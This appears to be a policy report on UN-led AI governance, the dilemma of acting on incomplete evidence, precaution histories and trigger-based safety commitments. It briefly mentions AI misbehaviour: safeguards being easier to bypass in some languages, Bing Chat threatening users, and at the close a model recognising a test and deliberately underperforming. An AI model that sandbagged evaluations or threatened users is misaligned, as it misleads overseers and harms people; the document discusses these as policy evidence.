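A country may need its own tests partly because of language. The Panel found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and found evidence that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member at the University of Pretoria, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. The brief describes how a country can check a system for itself using test questions developed with native speakers.

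Such a test can be fairly small. Suppose a Caribbean health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot can advise patients in the local creole. Native speakers and doctors prepare 200 medical questions in creole and in English. The chatbot answers 95% correctly in English and 70% in creole. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

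1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

This gives about 3 percentage points for English and 6 for creole, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. The numbers are invented, but a real ministry could find a problem of this size without owning a data centre. It could then choose another system, limit the chatbot to English or ask the supplier to improve it. The ministry could not have chosen among these options using an international report that gave only an average across languages.

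This brief was also the Panel's closest match to what governments had requested in the consultations. Whether governments can use it depends partly on money. WAM (2026) reports that a UN-supported network has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund. The target for initial pledges is about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. Divided equally among UNCTAD's 118 countries, $3 billion would give each about $25 million, which could pay for training and testing but not for a large data centre.

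### Binding follow-up and opposition to the UN

Some leaders want rules as well as shared evidence. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that customers should be able to switch off the systems they buy. She argued that only governments willing to legislate could limit the concentration of power. Macron wanted market access to depend on agreement with the Paris Call's principles.

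These proposals could be binding without a UN treaty. A government can require an off switch in a purchasing contract, and the EU can set conditions for companies that sell there. But a company could afford to lose Barbados as a customer, so small states would probably have to buy together or adopt the same conditions. Some developing countries care at least as much about whether richer ones keep their promises. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments.

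The United States is the main opponent of a central role for the UN. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back adoption. Supporters of the UN reply that AI risks cross borders, and that countries without leading AI companies should have a say in how others manage those risks.

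Kratsios's objection applies more to independent oversight of advanced models than to some other parts of the Bridgetown proposal. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident, or publish comparable test results, without giving anyone authority over American companies. The United States has accepted something similar in its incident channel with China. Independent oversight would be a much larger concession, and the framework's supporters may have to choose between it and American participation.

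China supports the UN process and is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the July meeting noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. They doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving a model that anyone can download.

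The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised another. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

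A text that every country must accept may contain little of substance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the main tension in the Dialogue as this: broad participation makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. Still, the negotiations will give the Panel its first chance to inform a text that governments write together. If the co-chairs hold most of the consultations before the Panel publishes its first full report, delegates will once again settle their positions before they have read the scientific evidence.

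## When to act on incomplete evidence

Even if the UN Panel's first full report reaches delegates before they settle their positions, it will leave some of their questions open. They will then face the evidence dilemma, having to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. The first Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, warned that waiting could leave governments unprepared for a risk or unable to reduce it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm.

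The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the risk of acting too late, but calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests responses such as better tests and monitoring after release. These would shorten the wait for evidence, but governments would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described much the same problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his argument that while a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", because people have invested in the technology and arranged their lives around it.

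Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, keep alternatives available, and prefer many small installations to a few huge ones. It did not rely on better prediction. A hospital follows this advice if it uses AI to read scans but keeps enough radiologists to read them without it.

Later experience suggests that the problem is serious but manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of attempts to control such risks. Governments did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants, and with systems like civil aviation, where competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They struggled when scientists had only just discovered how a harm arises, when the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, and when the technology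 was a broad, loosely defined set of abilities. Advanced AI has all three of these features, and the small number of leading developers only partly offsets them.

### A simple model of acting or waiting

Suppose that acting now costs C and prevents a possible harm, H. C includes any benefits that people lose because of the restrictions. A government that waits will learn whether the harm is real, which has probability *p*. If it is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, there is a probability *q* that the government has left it too late and suffers H. Otherwise it pays C and prevents the harm. On average, waiting therefore costs

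p[(1 − q)C + qH].

With *p* = 0.1, H = 100 and C = 3, the better choice depends on *q*:

| Chance that waiting is too late (q) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 100) = 5.15 | 3 | Act |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100) = 1.27 | 3 | Wait |

The harm is equally likely and equally bad in both rows. The two choices are equally good when *q* is about 0.28. Public arguments about AI risk tend to focus on how likely a disaster is, but a government also needs to know how quickly its chance to prevent one will disappear. That depends on how fast AI improves, how long a law takes to pass and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it for download, so *q* is high for that decision. António Guterres said in July that "the cost of waiting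 is rising", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is partly a claim about *q* that researchers could examine.

They can also inform *p*. If *q* is 0.5, acting has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds about 6%. Experts who think loss of control is implausible and those who think it is likely would put *p* on opposite sides of that threshold, so their disagreement affects whether to act.

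Scientists and economists can also estimate the size of a harm, though often only roughly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a likely range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024.

Governments should decide how to value C and H, because this means deciding how long a delay in new medicines is worth accepting for a smaller chance of mass deaths. The people harmed by the delay and the people at risk of dying without it may live in different countries. A panel can say that waiting six months would probably double *q* and leave that choice to governments.

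The model leaves out several ways early action can go wrong. Early action may fail. Suppose it works only half the time, while a government that waits learns enough to choose a measure that always works, if there is still time. Acting now then costs 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 8 on average, compared with 5.15 for waiting. With these numbers, early action has to work almost 80% of the time to be the better choice. It may also do harm, for instance if only the largest companies can afford to follow a rule and their smaller competitors close. And it may be hard to reverse, because officials and companies adapt to a rule just as they adapt to a technology. A government could still be paying for a measure years after learning that the danger was not real.

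The model also includes only two choices, acting fully or waiting passively. If a government instead spent 0.5 on monitoring that reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.1, its average cost would be 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77, which is lower than the cost of either choice in the first row.

### How much evidence to require

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses both statements to illustrate how requiring evidence of harm before regulating can be self-defeating, because without regulation the evidence may never appear.

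Some researchers argue that the existing evidence about AI risks is skewed. AI companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on the choices that led to this behaviour. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, so they notice a model's openly hateful statements more readily than its subtle associations. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before the one that destroyed it.

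Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The example shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because the worst harms feared from AI have not happened. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

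Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, while process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence whichever risks turn out to matter.

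"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By its count in February 2025, Canada and the UK each had only one of the 15, a government institute for AI. The incident reporting duties in the EU and California serve the same purpose.

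Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that these measures are burdensome by noting that the largest developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. They say that making a few extra companies register their models carries practically negligible risk. That is convincing for registration, but an independent assessment could be expensive for a small developer. Governments would also need people to read the reports, or they would learn little from the extra paperwork.

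The work that Casper and colleagues criticized included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, who wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

The two sides have since moved closer. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued that policy should draw on evidence and speed up its production. They favoured more testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Newsom had asked for expert guidance after his veto, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave him similar advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The disagreement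 is harder to resolve for severe risks where clear evidence may not appear until a disaster happens.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton doubt that anyone can estimate *p* for such risks. Casper and colleagues quote their view that the exercise is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour resilience (the ability to limit damage and recover from it) over pre-emptive restrictions on who may have powerful models. They worry that such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile. They also think many defences belong outside the model. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email does not show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email service can look for other signs of fraud.

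Resilience reduces H whichever danger appears. Bengio and colleagues see an important role for it, for example in stronger critical infrastructure, because other precautions will probably fail to prevent some incidents. It works best against harms that start small enough for people to learn from them. It would help much less if the first serious event were irreversible, as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control could be. A government that declines to estimate *p* still has to choose, because if it does nothing, it is betting that the danger is small or that it will have time to respond.

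In practice these researchers agree on a lot. Narayanan signed both articles that Bommasani led, and Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write the 2026 Safety Report. They all support more disclosure by developers, which a government could require without deciding who is right about the risk of catastrophe.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards that governments were slow to address. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, about a century before Britain completed its ban. The warning about CFCs came in 1974, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. The agency's explanation for such delays is that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and it is clear who will pay them, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later.

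In its 12 lessons, the European Environment Agency advises governments to invest in long-term monitoring and to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, so as to avoid "paralysis by analysis". A second volume, from 2013, added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury. According to PreventionWeb, five of its stories show the benefits of a quick response.

These histories show that ignoring a correct warning can be disastrous. The agency's editors mostly chose cases in which the danger was real, so the histories can't be used to estimate how often warnings are correct. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

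Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, made a more thorough search. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had led to no regulation, cases in which critics had overlooked another hazard, or trade-offs between two risks. Only four were false alarms on which a government had acted:

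- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because of fears about cancer.
- American regulators were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills dangerous bacteria.

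The result depends partly on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Some of the cases they classed as unsettled may yet prove to be false alarms. One is the suspected link between mobile phones and brain cancer. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that phones probably do not cause the disease.

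The definition also excludes harm from alarms that regulators rejected. No health agency restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small 1998 study suggested a link with autism, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. A scientific panel on AI should consider that the public may react to its warnings before any government does.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their count does not quite support this. They started from critics' complaints, so their figure of four out of 88 measures how often those complaints hold up. Measuring how often precaution is mistaken would require a list of all precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about. Horizon scanners have a similar difficulty counting their own false alarms.

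The swine flu case also shows that a decision can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made soldiers ill at Fort Dix in NewJersey and killed one. President Gerald Ford's government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people received one, the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. But a flu pandemic in 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. In purely financial terms, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 3.5%, assuming vaccination would have prevented the entire loss.

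The officials' treatment of the alternatives is easier to criticise. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this only during a break, and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since only about a quarter of the doses in the 1957 pandemic had reached people before the large outbreaks began. But the disease never spread, so a stockpile would have spared people the vaccine's side effects, though it would have cost nearly as much.

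### Commitments triggered by agreed findings

A government or company can apply the same idea to AI by preparing a measure and promising to use it if a specified finding appears. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its model can help a novice make a pathogen, it will not release the model until the safeguards pass an independent check. People who disagree about how likely that finding is may still agree on how to respond to it. Such a promise also reduces *q*, because nobody has to start negotiating after the evidence arrives.

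The first Safety Report distinguished measures that respond to new evidence of danger from rules that require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the developer may then release the model under the first approach but has to wait under the second.

Most existing commitments come from companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable without further safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of 12 such policies, which found that nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

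The triggers are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Companies that write their own triggers can also remove them. Anthropic had said it was still working out a threshold for cyberattacks, but it dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, although it still tests for such abilities.

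Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter but not weaker. For cyberattacks, they would multiply the number of attempts each year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would have happened without AI. The result also depends on how the developer releases the model. For example, a model might add $2 billion a year in expected losses if anyone could use it through the company's servers, $0.2 billion if only vetted customers could use it, and $6 billion if it were published for download. If the agreed limit were $1 billion, the company could offer the model only to vetted customers.

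The numbers in that example are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber estimates as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. This seriously limits triggers based on expected harm, which require much of the evidence that governments lack. A trigger based on a specific test result would be easier to apply, though less closely connected to real damage.

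Somebody must also certify that a trigger has been met. The UN Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own thresholds, but without standard tests or outside verification. A company that judges its own model has a commercial reason to find it just below the threshold. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a weaker form of the same incentive. Government institutes have the technical skill, but other countries may suspect them of protecting domestic companies. The UN Panel has members from many countries, but it cannot demand access to a model.

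It would probably be best to divide the work. Two institutes from different countries could run the same test, and an independent panel could judge whether the results amount to the agreed finding. Governments would decide beforehand how to respond to that finding. The EU's qualified alerts already separate a scientific warning from the decision to act on it, and under the ozone treaty, the parties decide on adjustments.

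The agreement would also have to cover uncertain results. Suppose a trigger is met when a model can complete at least half of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and it completes 16 out of 40 (40%) in a test. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so its true success rate could be above half. The company may proceed if the evaluators have to prove danger, but if it has to prove safety, it must improve its safeguards or pay for more testing. With the same score on 400 tasks, the margin would fall to about 5 points, which would settle this case unless the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.
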